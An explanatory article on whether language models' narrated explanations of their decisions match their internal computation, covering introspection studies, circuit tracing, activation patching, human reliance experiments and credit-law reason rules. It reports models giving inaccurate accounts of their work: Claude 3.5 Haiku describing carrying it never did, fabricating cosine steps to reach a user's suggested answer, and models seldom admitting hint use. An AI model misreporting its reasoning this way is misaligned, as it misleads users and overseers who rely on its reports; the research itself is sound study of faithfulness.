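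Singh and colleagues re-examined two other types of experiment but did not rerun the test with planted preferences. In one, models had learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input words did as well or better, so the models may not have needed access to their own activations. In the other, researchers add a vector for a concept to a model's activations and ask whether the model notices anything. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Two models that had detected the real changes often reported these prompts as changes to their activations too, so they may have noticed only that something was unusual.

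They conclude that the current evidence doesn't establish that language models monitor their own processing. They call Plunkett's experiment the most carefully controlled positive result in the field and accept that it largely meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second remains open because the stored-fact explanation hasn't been ruled out. Binder's models could meet the first condition by simulating themselves, which involves nothing second-order.

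For explaining decisions, the second condition may be stricter than necessary. A loan program that prints "your missed payments took off six points" whenever they did so would fail it, as MYCIN would have, but its explanation would be faithful. The applicant needs the report to depend on the weights that decided her case. Singh and colleagues want evidence from inside the network that a separate process monitors the decision. In October 2026, Atkinson and colleagues found signs that reports and choices share a process, which helps the case for faithful reports but doesn't show that kind of monitoring.

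Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, built on the reality check by altering the activations of eight open models and asking the models whether anything had changed. None did better than chance. Ferrara also ran a simple classifier on the activations of two of the models, and it detected the alteration 75% and 96% of the time. A model trained for the task classified all 200 test trials correctly. A network can therefore contain information that it doesn't report until it is trained to, which fits the improvement that Plunkett and colleagues got from training. But detecting an artificial disturbance is a different task from reporting a preference.

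### Beyond planted weights

Planted preferences are recent and distinct, and no other part of the training pushes the model to deny them. A lender's model may have learned gradually, from millions of documents, to mark down foreign surnames, so success in reporting Macbeth's preferences about ceilings doesn't show that a model would report this bias. The researchers also gave the models the five attributes and asked for a number for each. As Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, this tests what a model can report when asked, not what it mentions on its own. It therefore doesn't show whether a lender's model would tell an applicant that her surname mattered if she didn't suspect it and so didn't ask.

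The reported weights also describe Macbeth's general taste, not any single choice. To explain a choice, a narrator would have to combine the weights with the two condos' features, which Plunkett and colleagues did not ask the models to do.

Finally, the test assumes that the decision follows a weighted sum. Suppose a model prefers large condos when the ceilings are high and small ones when they are low. Over many varied choices the two effects would roughly cancel, and logistic regression would give floor area a weight near zero. A model that reported zero would get a perfect score even though floor area often decided the choice, and five numbers couldn't express the real rule. Atkinson and colleagues kept only models whose choices closely matched the planted weights, partly to ensure their decisions were close to a weighted sum, but nobody can select a lender's model this way.

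## Tests against measurements inside the network

When researchers plant preferences in a model, they know what a correct report should contain. For a model in ordinary use, they have to measure what produced an answer inside the network and compare the model's narrative with those measurements. The clearest example so far comes from an addition problem.

### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers broke the model's activations into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and traced how the features influenced one another and the answer. They found two parallel paths. The first estimates the size of the sum from features for "something near 36" and "something near 60", and gets roughly 92. The second finds only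 the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. The model answers 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). In this method, which children learn at school, the tens can't be added until the 1 is carried, but the traced paths contain no carried 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding. The narrator trained on "it has a red beak" had the same problem, since it too learned to explain by imitating what people had written.

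Tests that only change the input would have trouble catching this. If the sum is changed to 36 + 58, carrying and the two paths both give 94, so an observer who believed the narrative would still predict the answer. The narrative also contains a valid proof that 95 is correct. Wick recommended this kind of substitute for expert systems, and a pupil would learn more from it than from an accurate account of the two paths. But it would mislead an engineer trying to find out why the model sometimes gets sums wrong.

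The researchers also tested the last-digit path by intervening on it. The same feature is active when the model fills in the year in a citation to volume 36 of *Polymer*, a journal that began around 1960, because 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model changed the year to 1998.

Other narratives matched the measurements better. In one case, the model read about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure and severe abdominal pain, and it had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The question did not mention preeclampsia, but features for it were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, so the stated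 diagnosis had influenced its choice.

In a third case, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that multiplying it by 5 gave 4. In the trace, the model worked backwards from the user's 4, using the coming multiplication by 5 to arrive at 0.8. Whenever the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its steps to reach the new one.

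We can't estimate from these cases how often narratives are false, because the researchers chose examples where the tracing had worked. Anthropic warns that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be artifacts of the tools. The untraced part could in principle contain something like carrying. A person also needs several hours to interpret the trace for a prompt of a few dozen words, so no lender could do it for every applicant.

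### Copying an activation from one run to another

Activation patching is a simpler measurement that a program can repeat thousands of times. Suppose a lender uses a language model that reads an application mentioning "two missed payments" and refuses with a probability of 0.9. If the application mentions "no missed payments" instead, the probability is 0.2. To find where in the network the missed payments have their effect, a researcher can:

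1. Run the model on the original application and save its activations.
2. Run it on the altered application.
3. Run the altered application again, but replace the activation at one word and one layer with the saved one.
4. Measure how far this raises the probability of refusal:

effect = p(refusal, altered and patched) − p(refusal, altered)

If patching layer 12 at the word "payments" raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.7, the effect is 0.5 out of a possible 0.7. That activation carries most of the information about the missed payments that the model used. Patching an activation that recorded the missed payments but had no influence on the decision would leave the probability at 0.2. The researcher repeats this for every word and layer to get a grid of effects.

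The altered application is the foil, so a grid made by changing the number of missed payments doesn't measure the effect of the applicant's surname, which is the same in both runs.

### Comparing the causes of the answer and the explanation

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, made one grid for a model's answer and another for the explanation it wrote afterwards. For the explanation, they averaged the effects over all its words. Their score, causal faithfulness (CaF), is the cosine similarity of the two grids:

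CaF = (C_a · C_e) / (‖C_a‖ × ‖C_e‖)

C_a is the grid for the answer, and C_e is the grid for the explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP makes a similar comparison, but only by input word. Suppose both the refusal and its explanation depend entirely on the words "missed payments", but the refusal depends on their activations in an early layer and the explanation on those in a late one. Comparing them by word gives a score of 1, but comparing them by word and layer gives 0 because the layers don't overlap. Neither CaF nor CC-SHAP takes into account what the explanation claims.

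Yeo and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, each in a basic version and a version trained further for chat. The table gives their scores out of 100 on common-sense questions. The last column gives scores for the test with inserted adjectives and adverbs.

| Size | CaF, basic version | CaF, chat version | CC-SHAP, chat version | Inserted words, chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 13 | 25 | 74 | 57 |
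| 9B | 18 | 39 | 89 | 57 |
| 27B | 34 | 37 | 15 | 59 |

The chat versions scored higher, which Yeo and colleagues count as a benefit of the further training. But the gap is small for the largest model, and the comparison is not quite fair because the prompts for the basic versions included three worked examples and those for the chat versions included none. The tests also give conflicting results. Between the 9B and 27B chat models, CC-SHAP falls from 89 to 15, while the other two scores hardly change.

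Yeo and colleagues blame SHAP for some of this, because it runs the model on texts with arbitrary words missing, unlike anything in the model's training. They took sentences that violate common sense, replaced a few words to make them sensible, and checked how often each method rated those words as more important than the rest. In the altered sentences, SHAP did so 12% of the time and patching nearly 95%. This comparison favours patching, which was almost certain to pick out those words because it measures the effect of replacing them. Their objection to a common form of patching, which adds random noise to the input instead of changing words, is more convincing. With noise, the model gave both possible answers similar probabilities. It apparently could no longer do the task, so restoring an activation might only repair the damage done by the noise.

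### Looking for the concepts the explanation mentions

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroFaith*, start from the text of the explanation. They list the concepts it gives as reasons, look for each one inside the network, and compute

faithfulness = concepts found to matter / concepts mentioned

One of their tasks uses questions that need an intermediate step, such as the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. The intermediate step is Ingmar Bergman, and the answer is Sweden. The model answers, then explains, and another language model extracts the intermediate step from the explanation. The researchers translate the model's activations into words with Patchscopes, a method in which a language model describes an activation inserted into it. The explanation passes if "Ingmar Bergman" appears in any description from the part of the network where earlier work found such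 steps.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Explanations that passed, right answers | Explanations that passed, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.1% | 48.4% | 57.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.6% | 60.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.3% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 51.1% | 32.6% |

When they answered correctly, all four models named the right intermediate step more often than the researchers could find it in their activations. Gemma 2 27B named it in 77.8% of these cases, and the researchers found it in 64.9%. Nearly a third of the model's explanations for correct answers named a step that was not found in its activations. The translation may have missed some of these steps, but the model may also have linked *Persona* directly to Sweden and identified the director only when explaining its answer.

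Finding "Ingmar Bergman" does not prove that the model used it. Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku used the intermediate step in a similar question, which asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Replacing the features for Texas with those for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, so that step did affect it. The trace also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so "Because Dallas is in Texas" is a true but incomplete reason. For classification tasks, Bhan and colleagues use a second version of their measure, which manipulates a concept and checks whether the prediction changes.

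Their score also penalises false reasons but not missing ones. If a narrative mentions income and missed payments, and both mattered, it scores 2 out of 2 even if the surname mattered more. A narrator could improve its score by giving only the reason most likely to be correct. The tests with inserted words detect omissions but don't penalise false reasons.

A developer could also skip the narrator and show users the translated activations, which would at least come from the computation behind the decision. But users given a list such as "Persona, Ingmar Bergman, Sweden" would have to guess how the items are connected. Karvonen and colleagues found this problem with similar descriptions.

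### Training a model on the measurements

Measurements inside the network can also provide the training target that human rationales can't. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, ran three kinds of measurement on a language model and trained narrators to state the results in words. Training minimises

−log p(E | q)

where q is a question about the model and E is the answer that the measurement gave. If two models behave differently inside, their narrators therefore learn different answers, even if a person would explain both in the same way.

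Their first kind of question is about what a feature responds to. The narrator receives the feature's direction in activation space, inserted where a word would normally go, and describes it, for example as "city names". The training descriptions were automatically generated labels for the features of a sparse autoencoder. The table shows how well different narrators described features and whole activations of Llama 3.1 8B. For new features, another language model rated how closely each description matched the existing label. Whole activations have no labels, so their score is the correlation between the real activations and those predicted from the description, multiplied by 100.

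| Narrator | Match with labels | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B did better than Qwen, a model almost nine times its size. It also learned faster. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% of its final match with the labels, while Qwen reached 35% of its own lower final score. Li and colleagues attribute this to privileged access. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier relative, described Llama 3.1 8B as well as the copy did. Song and colleagues had asked for this kind of comparison with a nearly identical model. The result suggests that a narrator needs activations similar to the decision model's but doesn't have to be the same model.

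The second kind of question is about the effect of activation patching. The model is given "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The narrator has to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, to what (for example, "Italy"). The third kind concerns exam questions followed by a hint such as "Hint: A". The narrator has to predict whether removing the hint would change the model's answer and, if so, to what. The decision model was Qwen3-8B for both tasks. The table gives the share of cases in which the narrator got both parts right.

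| Narrator | Effect of patching | Effect of removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained scores make the improvement look larger than it is. About half of the answers in each task stayed the same, so a narrator with access to the original answer could get nearly half the cases right by always predicting no change. Llama's totals are not far above that, though it had learned to tell many of the changes apart. The trained copy's 83.4% is strong by any of these comparisons. Without training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, consistent with the earlier finding that models seldom report using hints.

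"Without the hint, the answer would have been C" is a real reason for a decision, and a user could understand it. However, as with the reports on planted preferences, the narrator gives this reason only when someone asks about it. The lender could also check the statement with very little work by deleting the hint and running the model again. Trained narrators would save more work on tasks that need hours of measurement, such as describing thousands of features.

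Li and colleagues keep the original model fixed and train a copy to describe it, because training changes the copy's own behaviour, so the narrator is not quite explaining itself. This could work for a lender, with the original making the decisions and the copy explaining them. But if the lender later retrained the original, the copy would keep describing the old model until somebody measured the new one and trained the copy again.

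The narrator can also learn errors from the tools that produced its training answers. An automatic label may be wrong, or may describe what activates a feature but omit its effect on the output. When the researchers scored descriptions by how well they predicted activations, the original labels scored 43.3 and the narrator trained on them scored 45.1. The answers about patching come from actual experiments, but each experiment replaced activations across about a quarter of the network's layers at once, so a narrator trained on them can't identify which layer mattered.

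Li and colleagues say that when the stakes are high, people must check such statements against more rigorous methods. They also worry that accurate self-descriptions could make users trust a model too much, or help a badly behaved model deceive the people testing it.

### Whether choosing and reporting share parts of the network

A trained narrator can learn to give correct answers without drawing on the process it describes. Atkinson and colleagues therefore distinguish a faithful report, which matches what the model does, from a grounded one, which also comes from the process it describes. In their earlier experiments on planted preferences, choices and reports depended on more similar parts of the network in models that reported accurately than in those that did not. But this result relied on estimates of each part's contribution, so they tested it with an intervention.

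Each model had learned a new character's preferences through a small set of added weights, arranged in matrices. The researchers ranked the matrices by their importance for choosing, switched off all but the top few, and asked the model to report its preferences. They also did the reverse, ranking by importance for reporting and testing the choices. They then measured how much of the added weights' effect remained:

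share recovered = 1 − D(full, k matrices) / D(full, none)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of output probabilities differ. If the full model differs by 2.0 from one with none of the added matrices, and by 0.5 from one with only ten of them, those ten recover 75% of the effect. The accurate reporters needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many matrices as the inaccurate ones to recover the same share. The weights that mattered for choosing were evidently responsible for much of the reporting too.

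This test doesn't require anyone to read the reports, so it would work even if a model wrote in an unfamiliar language or about something researchers couldn't check. It is not yet reliable enough to judge a single model, because the similarity between the parts used for choosing and those used for reporting varied widely among accurate reporters, and some of them scored no higher than inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues regard high similarity as good evidence for a report and low similarity as weak evidence against it. They suggest that an accurate reporter with low similarity might be giving correct answers for unrelated reasons.

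A report can also depend on a preference and still get it wrong. After training on the choices, the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose well, but their reports correlated negatively with their choices. Since the researchers had drawn the preference weights at random, this suggests that the reports contained some information about the preferences, but often with the wrong sign. Atkinson and colleagues have not explained why. Researchers have tried the method only on preferences that fit a weighted sum and were learned through small additions to a finished model.

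### Noticing an inserted concept

Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) announced the study that started the type of concept-insertion experiment Singh and colleagues re-examined. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They inserted a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking the model about it. The probability of a "yes" was 0.3% with an insertion and 0.2% without. When they added a document on how a model might detect such a change, these figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. The model could often pick the inserted concept from a list of nine, though it never identified cats or bread. The researchers call this "intervention reporting" and don't claim that the model monitors its own processing.

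Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, inserted a concept at one of ten words and asked three models to identify the word. The models' average accuracy ranged from 44% to 66%, compared with 10% for guessing, but the researchers had selected concepts that the models were good at locating. Using activation patching, they found one small group of components that affected whether the model reported a change at all and another that helped it choose the word. When they reset the first group to its normal state, the model often reported no change even though the second group still carried the location.

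Noticing an inserted concept requires much less than explaining a decision. A model that reports the concept "foreign" while reading an application has identified something in its activations, but not whether the concept contributed to the refusal. To explain the refusal, it would have to connect the concept to the answer and distinguish it from the many other active concepts that made no difference. Inserted concepts may also be easier to notice because they don't belong in the text. A bias learned in training would be part of the model's normal processing, with nothing unusual to detect.

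## What narratives do to the people who read them

Most people who read a narrative can't look inside the network to check it. Suppose a loan officer sees a model's recommendation to refuse an applicant, followed by two sentences of reasons. She may find the reasons clear and convincing, become more willing to follow the model, or make better lending decisions. Studies often treat these outcomes as one, but if the recommendation is wrong and the reasons persuade her to follow it, she makes a worse decision while thinking better of the system.

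Questionnaires can measure whether people like a narrative or say they trust the system. Reliance is how often people actually follow the system's advice, and it helps them only if they follow right advice more readily than wrong advice. Researchers need tasks with known answers to find out whether people make better decisions.

### Approval

Ehsan and colleagues tested their *Frogger* narrator on 128 people, who each watched five videos of a move. Each move came with three reasons: one from the network, one that three researchers judged the best human reason, and one picked at random from the collected human reasons. Participants rated whether each reason gave them confidence in the character, sounded human, justified the move and helped them understand it. The network's reasons scored well above the random ones and below the best human ones. In a second study with 65 people, 48 said the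 longer, more detailed reasons gave them more confidence in the program's ability, and 15 chose the shorter ones.

However, human players chose the moves in the videos, so there was no program's computation for the reasons to match. Participants still rated how well the reasons explained the character's behaviour. Some judged a reason by asking whether they would have given it themselves, which measures plausibility.

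Ratings of SHAP-based stories have a similar weakness. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, asked 66 lay readers whether GPT-4's stories were convincing interpretations of a model's predictions, and they said yes 93.2% of the time. These readers saw the story and a list of the features but no SHAP scores, so they couldn't have noticed if the story reversed a feature's effect. The 36 data scientists who saw the scores said yes 77.8% of the time, and five objected that the stories made assumptions that might be wrong. In the paper's own example of a refused loan, the story describes the applicant as living in his own house, but the data list him as renting.

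In another of their surveys, people's approval of a story depended little on whether it used information about the model. The survey used pictures that a classifier had labelled wrongly, such as a lighthouse labelled "missile". Blurring a cloud in that picture changed the label, so one story compared the cloud to the trail of a missile launch. Another, written without this information, attributed the label to the lighthouse's long shape. The 82 respondents found stories that used information about what had affected the classifier at least as convincing as their own explanations 75.4% of the time, compared with 66.8% for stories written without it.

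### Following good and bad advice alike

Many earlier studies found that people decide better when an AI system explains its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the systems in these studies were more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with the system more often would have improved their results. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and an explanation persuades people to accept an extra tenth of all recommendations, right or wrong. Over 100 cases, people using a model that is 90% accurate gain nine right answers and lose one. With a model that is 50% accurate, they gain five and lose five. The explanation doesn't help them tell good advice from bad in either case.

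Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or to answer reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted influential words. For the LSAT questions, people wrote explanations of one or two sentences, because no automatic method was good enough at the time.

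On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence score beat both, at 89%. Those who also saw an explanation reached 88%, and explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw these explanations did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the model's mistakes there were easy to spot.

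Another version of the explanations added an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the model's confidence was low. People then followed its low-confidence advice less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Still, on the LSAT, 63% of those who received these explanations called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the confidence score.

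Experiments with explanations written by language models have often had similar results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a preregistered controlled experiment, found that explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including incorrect ones. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance without meaningfully improving average accuracy or how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. People who saw only the prediction already followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones. Persuasive explanations also made decision times longer and more variable, and fewer of their readers outperformed the AI.

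Explanations don't always increase trust. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found no significant difference in trust between a language model that explained its plans and one that didn't. People trusted a conventional planning program much more than either, and the study attributes this to the correctness of the program's plans.

### Reasons with nothing in them

People may respond to being given a reason without paying much attention to its content. To test this, researchers compare real explanations with empty ones, which they call "placebic" after the placebo in a drug trial. The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which an experimenter asked 120 people at a university copying machine to let him or her go first. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person,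 and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many agreed.

| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "Because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For a large favour, the empty reason made no difference, which popular accounts of the study often leave out. The evidence is also thin, because each group had only 15 people. The rates of 60% and 93% represent 9 and 14 people, so the effect depends on five people. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a statistical critique, reports a difference of 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14 and argues that the study is too noisy to support general claims. Folkes, in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), repeated the experiment with somewhat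 different requests and found that people did attend to the reason. They were less willing to help someone who didn't want to wait than someone who felt sick.

The control is useful even if the original finding is wrong. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used it in a study where people chose the age at which someone should start claiming a US Social Security pension to receive the most money, which few people know how to do. They divided 189 people into three equal groups, gave them ten practice cases with the right answers, then tested them on ten new cases without help. During practice, one group also read empty explanations, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." Another read useful ones, for instance that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. The researchers wrote both kinds,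 but participants believed they came from an AI agent.

In the test, people's answers were off by an average of 3.05 years after empty explanations, 2.87 after none and 2.52 after useful ones. The useful explanations were significantly better than the empty ones. People who received useful explanations also earned significantly higher accuracy bonuses than people who received none, but the difference in average error between those two groups could have been chance. Both groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the agent, so satisfaction ratings would not have shown which explanations taught people anything. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) used the same three conditions with chess puzzles, and useful explanations again led to better test results than empty ones.

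Shymanski and colleagues expected people to be more satisfied with the practice when they got empty explanations than when they got none, but found no significant difference. Satisfaction was related to performance, so people may have been reporting how well they thought they had done.

### Sixty energy forecasts

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) combined this control with narratives based on SHAP scores. Its decision model forecasts the weekly electricity use of a household near Paris from the household's use in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote narratives for 60 forecasts, using a method whose results had scored above 4 out of 5 for quality in earlier work.

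The same two language models stood in for human readers and made 2,730 judgments across five tasks. In every comparison below, they had the same data, including the SHAP scores, with and without the narratives.

| Task | Correct without narratives | Correct with narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how wrong the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, with an added control | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how changing the inputs would change the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
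| Estimate the error after seeing five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise forecasts made from corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the first four differences is significant, so the study found no gain in accuracy on any task. However, it was too small to rule out moderate gains, and estimating the forecast's error may be a poor test. The first two tasks gave the judges the same information, yet their accuracy with narratives was 39.2% in one and 47.9% in the other, a larger gap than any difference the narratives made within either task. The judges had to choose one of four ranges for the error. Always choosing 5 to 15% would have been right for 29 of the 60 errors (48.3%), more often than the judges were right in either task. A SHAP narrative also explains why a forecast is high or low, which may be of little help in estimating its error.

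The control in the second task was a narrative written for a different week. With it, judges were 45.8% accurate and their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.90, compared with 3.95 with the right narrative and 3.81 with none. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, regardless of its content. The averages fit this conclusion, but the increases are small, and the one for the wrong narrative narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). The control also wasn't really empty, since it described a genuine forecast for the same household. In the first task, SHAP scores and accuracy statistics raised confidence from 3.33 to 3.81. Adding the narrative to the same data raised it to 3.92, but this further increase was not significant.

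The last task gives the clearest result. The researchers changed the records of previous weeks to be far too low in winter or too high in summer, then ran the decision model and SHAP again. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote narratives that described the new scores as if nothing were unusual. With these narratives, the judges recognised only 15% of the bad forecasts as unreliable, compared with 30% without them. They also accepted 98.3% of the ordinary forecasts, compared with 95.0% without narratives, though this difference may be due to chance. With equal numbers of good and bad forecasts, the narratives would lower the judges' overall accuracy from 62.5% to 56.7%.

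These narratives were faithful to the SHAP scores, and the scores described what the decision model did with the corrupted data. A narrative can therefore be faithful and still make a reader less likely to notice a bad decision. Lukassen and colleagues recommend showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the narrative.

The study used language models as readers, which limits what it shows about people. A model's confidence is a number it writes when asked, so these figures don't measure human trust. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 can also read the SHAP table, so a narrative that mostly repeats it gives them little new information. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that narratives would mislead people even more, because people are easily swayed by fluent writing. But narratives may also be more helpful to people who can't read the table.

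### When narratives help

Martens and colleagues asked 68 people questions about a credit model, sometimes with a SHAP chart and sometimes with a story. With the story, 83.8% chose the right one-sentence summary of the model's reasons, compared with 33.8% with the chart. This comparison favours the story, because the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to end each story with a summary. In a better test, people had to say how changing two features would affect the decision, and they were right 64.7% of the time with the story and 48.5% with the chart. The stories improved people's understanding of the explanation, but when people made the lending decision themselves, their decisions matched the model's 44.1% of the time in both conditions.

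Bank analysts have reported a similar benefit. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for detecting money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. Analysts found the SHAP charts slow to interpret because they had to know what each feature meant. Narratives replaced labels such as "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum" with phrases such as "a sudden spike in inflows", and analysts said this helped them decide sooner whether an alert deserved investigation. The bank did not run a controlled test, so it is not known whether the narratives also helped analysts miss fewer mules.

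*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides the best evidence that explanations can improve decisions. On LSAT questions, people were right 48.5% of the time when they saw only a language model's answer and 72.5% of the time when they also saw its explanation. The model itself scored 60%. With the explanation, people followed correct answers more often and corrected more of the wrong ones. With explanations written by experts, they were right 55.5% of the time.

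This differs from Bansal and colleagues' result on the same kind of question. Their explanations were short arguments that people had written to support each answer, including wrong ones, and an argument written for a wrong answer may hide its flaw. When a language model reasons badly, the mistake may show in its explanation. A reader with the question in front of her can check each step and see whether the argument works, even if the explanation isn't faithful. A loan officer can't do the same with "this applicant is likely to default", because nothing in the file settles whether it is true.

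In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about whether someone or something could be trusted. A language model's explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. The experiment did not compare these explanations with empty ones. If the explanations also revealed the model's answers, and those answers were usually right, people could have improved just by copying them.

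*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that people relied less on incorrect answers when they noticed inconsistencies in the explanation or when the model provided sources. Sun suggests that explaining why a model is uncertain may also help, by drawing attention to such inconsistencies. A developer who removes every awkward sentence to improve readers' ratings could also remove clues that an answer is wrong.

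None of these experiments tested whether a narrative helps someone contest a decision about herself. A loan applicant has information that the lender's model lacks. If she reads that a "critical" credit history counted against her, and she has repaid every loan on time, she can point to a specific mistake. But she can only dispute the reasons she is given. If the model lowered her score because of her surname and the narrative cites her credit history, she may disprove the stated reason and still not get the loan.

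## Narrated reasons where the law requires them

American credit law, European data protection law and British guidance call for different amounts of detail in the reasons given to a refused applicant, but a reason that merely sounds right does not satisfy any of them.

### Refusals under American law

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons. A lender can't just cite its internal standards or tell the applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score, according to a passage of the regulation that Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) quote in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Telling the refused applicant "You scored −3 and we require 0" would be accurate but wouldn't comply with the regulation.

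The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, explains the requirement further in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. It must give the actual reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The CFPB's example is "age of automobile". A narrator that replaced this reason with a more plausible one would make the notice unlawful.

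On the other hand, the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help. A short, accurate list meets the requirement, and turning it into a narrative adds risk. If a language model expands "missed payments" into "your missed payments suggest that you are struggling with debt", it adds a legally unnecessary claim that has no basis in the formula.

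The reasons must also come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. Suppose she fails the formula and a language model then writes the letter with her whole file in its prompt. If the letter cites a recent change of job, which isn't scored in the formula, it breaks the rule even if a loan officer would have found the change worrying. If she passes the formula but an officer refuses her after reading the file, the letter must give the officer's reasons. The lender also can't just list the factors that lowered her credit score, because they don't explain the refusal.

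### From scores to reason codes

Lenders usually produce these lists with reason codes, which are short standard phrases that each belong to one factor in the scoring system. The CFPB accepts various ways of choosing them and describes two. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of some group:

shortfall = group's average points for the factor − applicant's points for the factor

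The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. The comparison group can be either all applicants or only those whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score.

Suppose applicants just above the lender's cut-off have, on average, an income of 1.5, one missed payment and one year at their address. Applicants as a whole average an income of 3, one missed payment and two years. The refused applicant got 2 points for income, −6 for missed payments and 1 for her address, so her shortfalls are:

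| Compared with | Group's average score | Income | Missed payments | Years at the address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants just above the cut-off | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| All applicants | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The lender chooses the foil when it chooses the group. Missed payments come first in one row and income comes first in the other. A notice that listed both factors would be lawful with either group. A notice that gave only missed payments would be defensible with the first group but not with the second, where income accounts for half of the eight-point gap.

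For a formula that adds up points, SHAP with the group's average as its baseline gives the same numbers with the signs reversed, so a lender could use it to choose the codes. Other baselines can produce the wrong main reason. Suppose an applicant with no income, one missed payment and one year at her address scores −2. Her missed payment is no worse than either group's average, so both of the CFPB's methods give income as the main reason. SHAP with a baseline of 0 for everything assigns 0 to income and −3 to missed payments, so the notice would list the missed payment as the main reason. This result doesn't meet the CFPB's requirement that other methods produce results substantially similar to those of the two it describes.

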